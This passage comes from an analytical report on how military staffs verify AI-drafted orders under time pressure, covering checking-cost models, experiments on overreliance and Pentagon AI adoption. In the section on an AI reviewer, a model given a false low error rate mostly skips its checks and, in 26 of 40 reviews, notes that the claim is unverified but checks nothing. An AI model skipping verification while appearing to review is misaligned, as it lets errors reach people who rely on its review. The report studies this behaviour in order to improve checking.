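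Trading some accuracy for speed looks sensible here, because participants were asked to treat as many aliens as possible while staying accurate. At 41 seconds per alien, a person who sees the advice first treats about 29 in 20 minutes and scores about 21.7 points. At 55 seconds, a person in the slower group treats 22 and scores about 16.6. The faster group also loses more points through poor prescriptions (7.6 compared with 5.2), but seeing the advice first is still better unless losing a point does more than about twice as much harm as gaining one does good. A wrong grid reference might well do that much harm.

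In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied how long participants had to give a first answer separately from how long they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. Participants did spatial reasoning and estimated how many objects they saw. They followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision, which could mean more right answers, more wrong ones or both. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

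These results suggest that people under time pressure tend to keep whichever answer they already have. When the AI's advice comes first, they start from its answer and accept more of its mistakes. When people answer first, changing their minds takes time, and Cao and colleagues found that they kept their own answer more often when they had less time for the final decision. Swaroop and colleagues connect this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Haduong and Smith's experiment fits less well, because its participants also answered first but accepted more wrong advice under the deadline.

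If this explanation is right, it matters for staff work because officers often receive an AI-drafted estimate to check before they have formed a view. At Fort Polk, by contrast, the plans officer had worked out the plan before AI drafted the order from the officer's talk.

### People who accept wrong advice tend to keep doing so

Swaroop and colleagues could use what people did in the first half of a session to predict who would accept the most bad advice in the second half. The predictions held with and without the countdown, so time pressure alone does not explain the pattern. Personality questionnaires predicted very little.

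People who accepted bad advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. Those who accepted it more often never clearly beat both. This comparison is partly circular, because rejecting bad advice raises the score, but the result mostly held when the researchers grouped people by how often they accepted bad advice in the first half of the experiment and compared their scores in the second.

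The two groups also needed different kinds of help. On hard puzzles with the countdown, people prone to accepting bad advice scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but were faster when they saw the advice first. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact on a few dozen people, so the result needs a proper test. If it holds, requiring everyone to answer first would waste the time of people who already check well.

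Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found similar differences between people when there was no deadline. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing trust in chatbots influenced whether they checked more than anything about the answer itself.

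Participants who always checked or never checked do not seem to have been weighing the risk of each answer. But participants received 10 pence for each question they answered, so anyone who cared only about the money had little reason to check. Participants who consulted another AI were more likely to be right, but those who searched the web were not. A record that an officer has checked a draft is therefore of little use unless it also shows what the officer compared it with.

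In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. The countdown did not significantly increase their acceptance of bad advice when they saw the advice first. But people who had worked with the countdown kept up much the same pace after it was removed, though practice may explain part of that. A staff that learns to skim drafts in a hurried exercise might keep skimming when it has more time.

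### Military officers and trained experts

Few of these experiments involved soldiers. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had a clear answer, while in others an attack offered a military advantage but carried a high risk to civilians or infrastructure. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had read the scenario.

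Participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases that clearly justified an attack, 2 percent of those that clearly did not, and 60 percent of the morally difficult ones. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of the time limit or the AI on the share of attacks. They do not say how often the AI was right, so the results do not show how often participants accepted wrong advice. In the difficult scenarios, it may not be clear which advice was wrong.

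The participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. That goes further than the data, because people can feel slightly less responsible and still make the same decisions.

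Salatino and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments with automated aids. In the first, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people look for dangerous items in X-rays of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. People with an aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. But the shorter limit affected performance with and without the aid, so reliance on the aid cannot explain the whole effect. In the second, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions. Participants noticed fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

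Even trained professionals can rely more on AI advice when they work against a timer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, and then to do so again two weeks later with an AI's help. The experts had a timer for half of the images, and they relied more on the AI for those.

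Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts were more likely to adopt the AI's estimate when it was close to their own earlier, mistaken one. The timer appeared to weaken this tendency, perhaps because people in a hurry are less likely to compare the advice with their own view. The tendency limits how much a staff can gain from having officers form their own view first. If an officer and the AI both underestimate a river's width, their agreement will make the officer more confident in the wrong figure.

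### Ten or thirty minutes to decide from documents

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) set the task closest to staff work in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people a set of documents that differed in relevance, reliability and point of view, and either 10 or 30 minutes to make a decision about a civic problem and defend it in an essay. People in pilot studies had needed about 20 minutes, according to Fu, who writes for the University of Chicago's computer science department.

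Participants could use a language model for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. With 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who started without it wrote better essays, and those who had it from the start remembered less of the documents.

The first result is consistent with sensible use of the model, which can summarize documents that nobody has time to read. The second is harder to explain that way, because people who started alone improved a lot with 20 extra minutes, while people who started with the model hardly improved. If only a lack of time had kept those who started with the model from reading more, they should have used the extra minutes to read. Fu reports that, once they began writing, they went back to the documents less and added few arguments beyond the model's. Participants also rated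 their own critical thinking nearly the same across conditions, so they probably did not notice the problem.

Zhi and colleagues scored essays instead of planting errors, so they did not measure how many wrong claims people accepted. Their experiment still shows that a later deadline may not lead to a better check. A brigade staff given three more hours might spend them polishing the AI's draft, unless somebody sets that time aside for reading the division's order.

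### What could carry over to a planning day

Most of the laboratory experiments gave participants too little time to check an AI's answer the way a military staff can. Someone with 30 seconds can accept the answer or guess. Given 24 hours, a staff can trace a figure to its source, ask the officer who wrote the report, divide a draft among six sections and return to it after a rehearsal. These experiments therefore show what people do when they can hardly check, but a staff also has to decide how much to check and when.

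The payoffs also differ from those in military planning. A participant who accepts a wrong answer loses at most 20 or 80 cents, and paid volunteers may want to finish quickly. In these experiments, the person who saved time also took the loss, whereas a brigade's platoons often suffer for its staff's errors, which gives the staff less reason to check. But officers may check more carefully because lives depend on the result.

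The AI's error rates were also high, because researchers need many errors to measure anything in a short session. Few drafts would stay in use if half their answers were wrong. Most of the experimental tasks asked for a single answer, while a draft estimate can get one line wrong or leave out a task. Shaw describes the puzzle experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

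The percentages therefore do not transfer to a headquarters, but some of their causes might. Forming a view before reading the AI's answer helped some people with one-minute puzzles, and starting alone helped with half-hour essays. Working without the AI first could also help with tasks that take several hours. A supply officer could spend perhaps five minutes writing down the expected fuel use and the two worst bottlenecks before opening the draft. Zhi's experiment suggests an exception when there is too little time to read the sources, because people who had the model from the start did best in that situation.

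Differences between people probably also carry over to staff work, since they appeared in two quite different tasks, one of which had no deadline. A chief of staff could find out who tends to let errors through by planting a few in drafts during an exercise and counting how many each officer catches. If the exercise also varied the deadline and recorded how long each check took, it would measure the rate at which trained officers with real sources find errors when they have hours instead of seconds, which the laboratory experiments cannot do.

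## What happens when checkers misjudge the error rate

An officer can follow the cost model exactly and still check for the wrong length of time, because the model relies on the officer's estimate of how often drafts are wrong. A staff that has never counted errors bases this estimate on the drafts it remembers or on what the vendor told it. A wrong estimate does little harm on one evening, but it becomes systematic overreliance if the staff keeps using it when a count would have corrected it.

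### What too much trust costs

Lijo calculates the loss for a checker who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain an error, but the officer believes only 1 percent do, so m is 10. As in the earlier examples, finding an error takes κ = 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The table compares the expected minutes per draft for this officer, one who knows the true rate, and one who assumes every draft is wrong.

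| Officer's belief | Checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of drafts are wrong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| 100% | 23.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25.4 |

The trusting officer finishes about 12 minutes sooner than the well-informed one but loses 33.5 minutes overall, so a commander who compared only their finishing times would wrongly favor the trusting officer.

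In general, an officer who trusts drafts too much loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided both officers would still check. The trusting officer's check is κ ln m minutes shorter, but m times as many errors get through, and the extra errors take up κ(m − 1) more minutes than if somebody had found and repaired them. Small misjudgments therefore waste little time. An officer who thinks drafts are wrong half as often as they are loses only 1.5 minutes per draft.

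This formula does not include the harm from a missed error. If that harm were ten times as great, the trusting officer would also check for longer, but would still lose 33.5 minutes.

The suspicious officer also misjudges the error rate by a factor of ten but loses only 7 minutes. Lijo advises checkers to "be wrong in the paranoid direction."

That advice holds only when drafts are fairly bad. An officer who trusts drafts too much can at most skip the check, which limits the loss when drafts are good. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong, skipping the check loses 2.5 minutes per draft, while overestimating the error rate tenfold loses 7. Underestimating the rate tenfold is the worse mistake only when the true rate is more than about 3.7 times the break-even rate, which on a quiet day means above 3.1 percent.

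When each planning minute is worth four ordinary ones (λ = 4), the error rate has to be above 13 percent. For drafts with a 10 percent error rate, the trusting officer then loses the equivalent of 15 ordinary minutes and the suspicious officer loses 28. A staff on a tight deadline therefore can't assume that checking too much is safer than checking too little.

### Consultants and GPT-4

Lijo estimates the harm of a wrong answer from a 2023 experiment with consultants, so its results are out of date as a measure of AI's abilities. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment, which involved 758 people from Boston Consulting Group. About half did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and those who had it worked faster and better.

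The other 373 had to advise an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interview notes with details that changed how the spreadsheet should be read. The researchers had tested the task to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

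| | Correct answers | Time | Coherence of the answer (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 7.3 |

Lijo's break-even harm of about 47 minutes per wrong answer is the 1,150 minutes that GPT-4 with the overview saved per hundred consultants, divided by the 24.5 extra wrong answers. For GPT-4 without the overview, the figure is 49 minutes.

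Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied too much on the AI. The consultants were faster and more often wrong, as Lijo's formula predicts for people who overtrust the AI. But Lijo points out that the data also fit people who knew the true error rate and checked little because a wrong answer hardly mattered to them.

The incentives don't settle whether the consultants misjudged the AI's error rate or had too little at stake to check carefully. The bottom 5 percent of performers lost a recognition that affects bonuses, but 105 of the 373 consultants got the answer wrong, so most of those 105 must have kept it, which suggests low stakes. However, the firm doesn't consider time spent when it evaluates performance, so the consultants gained little by finishing early and could have checked for longer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes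 or by telling participants the AI's error rate, but Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment changed both at once.

The consultants who received the overview were nearly five minutes faster than those who used GPT-4 without it, and about 11 percentage points less likely to be right. Low stakes can't explain this difference, because the stakes were the same for both groups. The overview may have raised people's trust in the AI without making the AI more accurate. The difference in correct answers could be due to chance, though, since it was significant only at the 10 percent level. If the difference is real, a headquarters that teaches prompting without teaching where the tool fails could increase overreliance.

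The quality of the writing was also misleading. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong answers written without it, and well above the unaided consultants' correct answers, which averaged about 6. A chief of staff who judged such work by how well it read would have concluded that the AI had improved it.

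### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the effect of a false belief by giving an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a false error rate. The reviewer checked 40 of the financial briefs described earlier. Twelve contained a planted wrong figure, so the true error rate was 30 percent. As before, a full check took nine lookups and was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 percent.

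When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up all nine figures in nearly every brief and missed no errors. When they gave a false rate of 3 percent, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. Nine wrong figures got through, so 22.5 percent of the briefs reached the client with an error. On average, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to missed errors.

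The reviewer calculated correctly. If 3 percent of briefs are wrong, a full check takes 27 minutes to save an expected 18, so skipping it is right. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief. The incorrect error rate changed only how much it checked. Training a checker like this to recognize errors would not help, because it never sees most of them.

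In a third version, the instructions again gave the error rate as 3 percent but warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still made 7 fewer lookups than when given the true rate, and 17.5 percent of the briefs went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing.

Real doubt about the error rate should have changed its decision, because a greater than 1 in 18 chance that the true rate was 30 percent instead of 3 would have put the expected rate above 4.5 percent and made a full check worthwhile. Lijo cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which found that warning AI code reviewers about misleading information was less effective than removing it. A headquarters that copies a vendor's accuracy figure into its AI reviewer's instructions might unintentionally cause the reviewer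 to skip the check, and adding a warning might not prevent this.

Leaving out the error rate can waste time. In another test, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer looked up every line of 20 drafts and correctly found no errors. Drafting and reviewing together took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the brief by itself, which also produced no errors. Giving the reviewer the correct error rate would have avoided the unnecessary checking in this test and the missed errors in the other one.

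### Checks that are not worth making

Other AI models check too much even when they have all the numbers. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 simulated problems. Each problem involved three decisions about whether to rely on imperfect partners, test them or help them. The instructions stated the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

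In 74 of the problems, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, and in 32 of these the test was not worth its price. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought one anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 problems and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 units and reduced later losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision.

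Staffs can waste time in the same way. If every vehicle in the brigade weighs less than 20 tons, nobody needs to find out whether a bridge on the route can carry 60 tons or 70.

Lijo's reviewer skipped worthwhile checks, while Chu and Huang's models ran checks that weren't worth doing. This may be partly because the reviewer only had to compare two costs, whereas the models had to plan three steps ahead. Among the models, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97 percent of the problems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a worthwhile test in 8 of 42 problems. A headquarters that wants AI to decide how much to check would have to test the particular model, since it could check too much or too little.

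Chu and Huang also looked at 15 problems in which the best first step cost slightly more but revealed how good a partner was. In one, a planner could rely on one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. After reserving both, the planner learned only whether at least one route had worked, so could not tell which adviser to trust next time. Over all three steps, this choice cost 9.282 instead of 8.681. Across the 15 problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper first step every time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14 times.

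The cost model of checking includes only one benefit of a check, which is finding errors in the current draft. A check also helps the staff judge how long to spend on later drafts. A staff that will use the same tool for months should therefore check more than it would by following the model, especially at the beginning.

### Why a staff may not find out

A staff that decides not to check drafts also stops collecting the evidence that could change its mind. Suppose it has good reason to think that 10 percent of its drafts contain errors, then has a week so hurried (λ = 10) that sending them out unread is right. If nobody complains, the staff may feel that the tool has proved reliable, even though it has learned very little.

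A formula in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) helps estimate how quickly such a feeling could build up. Trattner assumes that people average the accuracy they were told with the accuracy they have seen, giving the figure they were told the weight of a certain number of cases. Trattner also assumes that people learn after every case whether the AI was right. A staff that doesn't check the drafts doesn't find this out, but it might count each draft that nobody complains about as correct.

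If the staff gives its original 10 percent estimate the weight of 20 drafts, 36 unchecked drafts without a complaint lower the estimate to 3.6 percent. When λ later falls to 4, the estimate exactly equals the break-even rate, so the staff sees no reason to start checking again. But it should be spending five minutes on each draft, because the true rate is still 10 percent and three or four of the 36 drafts were wrong. Even a light check of five minutes per draft would probably have found two or three of those errors and kept the estimate near 8 percent.

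Complaints would also correct the estimate, but they don't always come. Company commanders may fix an order among themselves, as they did at Hohenfels, and a task missing from the order may not occur to anyone. When an attack goes badly, people have many things to blame besides a wrong movement time.

Skipping checks might also make later ones slower. Trattner proposes that people learn to judge evidence mainly by checking it themselves, which would mean that officers who stop checking get worse at it. If finding an error then took 10 minutes on average instead of 5, the break-even rate on a quiet day would double to 1.7 percent. Skipping even more checks would then seem justified, although skipping them had caused the slowdown. Trattner has only simulated this theory, so it remains a hypothesis.

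De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that even a careful user can end up misjudging a machine. In their example, a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform biopsies. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only after a biopsy, so if both decide against one, nobody finds out whether the patient was ill.

An intelligence section could have the same problem. Suppose an AI flags places where drone pictures suggest enemy vehicles, and patrols visit only those places. A good AI would flag 90 percent of the places with vehicles and 10 percent of the empty ones. This one is poor and flags 70 percent of the places with vehicles and 20 percent of the empty ones. If half of 100 places have vehicles, patrols find them at 35 flagged places and find nothing at 10.

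Each visit that finds a vehicle is 9/7 times as likely with the good AI, and each visit that finds nothing is twice as likely with the poor one. Together, the 45 visits multiply the odds that the AI is good by about 6.5, even though it is actually poor. The best evidence against it is at the 15 places where it missed vehicles, but nobody visits them. Officers who check only the tasks on an AI's list make the same mistake.

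De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the outcome depends on how often action is needed. If it is often needed, a user may become permanently convinced that a machine is better than they are when it is worse. If it is rarely needed, a user whose machine is better may never make up their mind. While they follow the machine, false alarms outnumber correct detections and their trust falls. They then go back to their own judgment, see that the machine would have done better, and begin to trust it again.

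An officer who keeps overruling a good tool may lack evidence that it is good. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that this behavior need not come from a dislike of machines. In the mathematical model, users who act only on their own judgment and compare the machine's advice with what happens eventually learn the truth about the machine. A staff could approximate this by having an officer write some estimates without AI, then comparing the officer's and the AI's versions with later events.

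People can also miss failures that are in plain view. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

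After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. People with no other task noticed failures very well whatever the system's reliability. The effect therefore seems to require competing work, which staff officers always have. The sampling model described earlier casts doubt on calling this complacency. Still, the result suggests that officers may check less carefully once a tool's drafts all seem much the same, which is another reason to plant occasional errors in drafts.

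### How many clean drafts would justify not checking

Lijo's test for skipping checks, which the DASH-3 winner would probably fail, requires a run of clean audits, meaning checks thorough enough to find nearly every error. If the tool's error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^k. The run has to be so long that this chance would be 5 percent or less if q were at the break-even rate. The number of clean audits needed is

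k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − break-even rate),

which is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three orders in one exercise, and the last column shows how many such exercises it would need.

| Price of a minute (λ) | Break-even rate | Clean audits needed | Exercises with three orders each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 352 | 118 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 83 | 28 |
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 10 |

If all three orders from an exercise were correct, the staff could rule out only error rates above 63 percent. No brigade will write enough orders to show that the error rate is low before its officers move on to other jobs.

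The true requirement may be higher. A 12-minute check finds only about 92 percent of errors, so the staff would need 385 clean checks of that length instead of 352. If the staff audits only the text of the drafts, no number of audits can show that the AI doesn't leave out tasks. One error among the audited drafts raises the requirement at λ = 4 from 83 checks to 131. A new version of the AI model can have a different error rate, in which case the staff has to start counting again.

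Lijo's experiment shows that such a count is possible when checking is easy. An automatic auditor compared 140 of Claude Haiku 5.5's briefs with the companies' accounts and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. About 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to put it below the break-even rate of 4.5 percent, so the review was unnecessary at those stakes. But there is no database of correct answers to check a military estimate against.

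The standard of 95 percent confidence is strict given how little a staff loses when it is only slightly wrong, so one way to make the test easier is to accept a small loss. If drafts are wrong twice as often as the break-even rate, skipping the check loses about 1.5 minutes per draft on a quiet day. A staff that accepts this loss needs 176 clean audits instead of 352. It could not relax the standard for items where a rare error might get soldiers killed.

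Units can also combine their records. If 28 brigades used the same version of the same tool and each audited three orders, they would have 84 audits, one more than they need at λ = 4. The average might not apply to a brigade with an unusual mission or poor data, but it would be much better than a guess.

Auditing 83 drafts for 12 minutes each takes about 17 hours, which a staff is more likely to have in garrison than in the field. The staff could build the record on quiet days and rely on it when λ is 4. But drafts written in a hurry from incomplete reports may contain more errors than the audited ones, so the record should include some drafts from exercises.

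Finally, a staff can count individual items instead of whole orders. In the linkup example, recalculating a movement time took two minutes, and a wrong time made another company wait 45 minutes. If the waiting were the only harm, the break-even rate would be 4.4 percent, and 66 correct times in a row would justify not checking the next one. A single exercise with three orders of 20 movement times each would provide 60, which is nearly enough. But the times in one order often depend on the same map data and assumed speed, so 60 times from three orders are weaker evidence than 60 from separate orders. If a wrong time could also put a company under its own artillery, the staff would need far more than 66.

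## AI drafting across US headquarters in 2026 and proposed checking rules

Nearly all US headquarters can now produce AI drafts, but few have probably audited enough of them to know how often they are wrong. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The first model was Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), published by the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. An official told a conference that by September 2026, 1.7 million people had used the site and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Combat units use it too. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining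 work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified paperwork, including planning and logistics, to its GenAI platform. The Department of War expects it to speed up routine tasks and free time for more important ones. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that the tool can handle sensitive information but not classified information. It can therefore help with a training order, but not with a secret order for a real attack. The Pentagon plans to put similar models on its secret and top-secret networks.

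In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The system supports battle management and targeting, using AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, commanders get options "within seconds" and make every decision themselves. The department promises rigorous testing but gives no error rate or estimate of how long a commander needs to check an option. Tracing an option back to the reports behind it will take an officer minutes at least.

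Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil, and in April 2026 they had made 100,000 in about two weeks. Spending 12 minutes checking one draft from each agent would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time, and would reveal little about each agent's error rate. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defense intelligence security official who did not work on Agent Network called keeping track of how every agent performs a major challenge.

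### Pressure for targets in wartime

The United States was at war with Iran in March 2026, when the news site Defense One published *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. In it, a former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat said that the pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict. After about two weeks, a force is working through its prepared list and commanders start asking how fast the staff can generate new targets. Analysts may have had months to examine the prepared targets, so the new ones are more likely to be wrong, and they arrive when staff most need the time for other work.

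Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users' judgment sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected it. The former official suggested that, given the urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". Military planners were using Anthropic's models in the Middle East, and one official at the company worried mainly that it had not validated them for compiling target lists.

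This is weak evidence of overreliance, because the former official is anonymous and was partly guessing, and the article gives no count of wrong or unchecked targets. But if the account is right, any headquarters that checked too little during the war had no measurements that could have revealed the problem.

### How an exception could become routine

Skipping a check in an emergency may be right, but the emergency schedule could become the normal one. One untested hypothesis is that AI drafts save a staff several hours, and its leaders, seeing that orders are ready early, set earlier deadlines or move some of the officers to other jobs. The next staff would inherit the shorter schedule and have no time to check drafts, even on a quiet day. Because it would check little, it would find few errors, and the new schedule would seem to work.

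Much depends on how leaders calculate the time AI saves. A section might spend 24 hours of work drafting an estimate by hand and 6 hours checking it. With AI, drafting might take 4 hours, but a proper check would take 8 because nobody in the section wrote the draft or knows where its figures came from.

| | Drafting | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 24 h | 6 h | 30 h |
| With AI and a proper check | 4 h | 8 h | 12 h |
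| After leaders take away the 20 drafting hours saved | 4 h | 6 h | 10 h |
| After leaders cut the total to a sixth, as AI did with drafting | 4 h | 1 h | 5 h |

AI saves 18 of the original 30 hours here. Problems arise when leaders cut more than 18 hours, which is easy to do because drafting time is more visible than checking time.

In the model, a shorter schedule has the same effect as a higher value for each planning minute (λ). An officer who has five minutes to check a draft that would deserve 12 on a quiet day may be making the best use of them. But if headquarters set the deadline for its own convenience, time is scarce only because of that choice, and whoever wrote the schedule is at fault for the overreliance.

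### Signs for and against

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that the quality of such work is still unproven. If review takes 27 percent as long as doing the work by hand, as in OpenAI's GDPval test, reviewing this report would take 54 hours. Michael's five hours may not include review, or much of the 200 hours may have gone to work that needs no review. But an office that budgets five hours for next year's report will have little time to check it.

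In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, another senior Pentagon official, describes a team that had lost people and still owed Congress a report. He recalls telling the team to use GenAI.mil and do its best. About a week later, the team came back and called the result its best report in five years. He doesn't mention anyone outside the team who judged the report, and he says there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains.

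In that example the team shrank before it turned to AI, the reverse of the order in the hypothesis. Some larger cuts followed the same order. The U.S. Army's plan to remove 1,000 positions from its headquarters staff, described in *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation*, came before GenAI.mil. Defense One (2026) puts the Pentagon's net loss of civilian staff at just over 10 percent and reports that the Joint Staff was among at least three organizations that did not give Congress the required explanation of planned cuts. In the title of *Civilian Workforce* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, urges the Pentagon to assess lessons learned so that it better understands the effects of reductions.

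AI may therefore be filling staffing gaps that leaders created for other reasons. A short-staffed section has too few checkers whatever the cause, but convincing leaders that AI saves less time than they think would not fill positions that were already empty before AI was introduced.

Staffs can also spend the time AI saves on things other than checking. The brigade at Fort Polk used it for wargaming and gave some to its battalions. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) imagines a staff officer who spot-checks AI products as if a junior officer had written them, makes small edits and leaves at 18:15, in time for dinner. That officer could still stay to check a draft more thoroughly when it needs it, as long as the schedule doesn't depend on the early departure.

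In some offices, AI may have changed too little for the hypothesis to apply. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience as a Pentagon planner to argue that action officers, who handle the Pentagon's daily paperwork, do essentially the same work as in 1956. Canter wants to automate much of this work and warns that offices could end up working at very different speeds. That could also shorten deadlines, if offices that use AI start to expect slower offices to answer as quickly as they do.

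### Smaller staffs and lost redundancy

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. Most of the reduction would come in areas such as combining intelligence and keeping running estimates. A smaller headquarters can spread out more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect.

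Richards and Arrington also warn that a staff can become too small to cope with a broken network or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. A smaller staff also has fewer chances to notice a mistake. If each officer independently catches 60 percent of errors, 40 percent get past one officer and 16 percent get past two.

Producing information is also not clearly separate from answering for it. The officer who updates the fuel estimate every day is the person most likely to see that a figure is wrong. If a headquarters replaces this officer with AI, it may have no one left who can check the estimate, even if someone still signs it.

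Canter's proposals suggest that automation carries less of this risk when it is used to route tasks. One assignment that reached Canter was weeks overdue because other offices had received it by mistake and let it sit for days. AI could route such tasks faster, and mistakes would be easy to find because the wrong office can send the task back. Canter considers analysis the riskiest step to automate and wants officers to frame the problem themselves before they turn to AI.

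### What evidence would settle the question

The hypothesis needs three findings from the same headquarters:

1. Its leaders shortened planning schedules or cut positions after AI arrived, and did so because of AI.
2. Its officers then spent less time checking each draft, on quiet days as well as busy ones.
3. Audits of the orders it sent out found more errors than a check of the right length would have left.

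The audits are necessary because a shorter check is appropriate when drafts have become more accurate. If schedules stayed the same, or if checks became shorter and missed errors did not increase, the hypothesis would be wrong for that headquarters. Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports impressive growth, but user counts can't test the hypothesis because they include people who check every line and people who check nothing.

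The end of the fighting with Iran allows one test of the hypothesis. The United States and Iran announced an interim peace deal on June 14, 2026, according to a news summary accompanying Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI Is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). If the war shortened checking time only temporarily, the busiest headquarters should have lengthened it again by the fall. If checking time stayed short even though the workload had fallen, that would support the hypothesis.

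The arrival of AI on secret networks allows a cleaner comparison of staff work with and without it, provided headquarters start recording deadlines, checking times and corrections before they get it. If some get it months before others, the later ones can serve as a control group. Richards and Arrington propose a pilot headquarters to test different AI-enabled staff designs. The pilot could also answer the question, but only if someone counts the errors that the smaller staff misses.

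### Checks that a staff puts off until later

A staff that has no time to check a draft before the deadline can plan to check it afterward. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines "verification debt" as the checking that people still have to finish before they can rely on a result. The paper is about scientists who work with AI, but staffs can have the same backlog. An unchecked result may be correct, and it does little harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt begins only when somebody uses the result in a later claim or decision.

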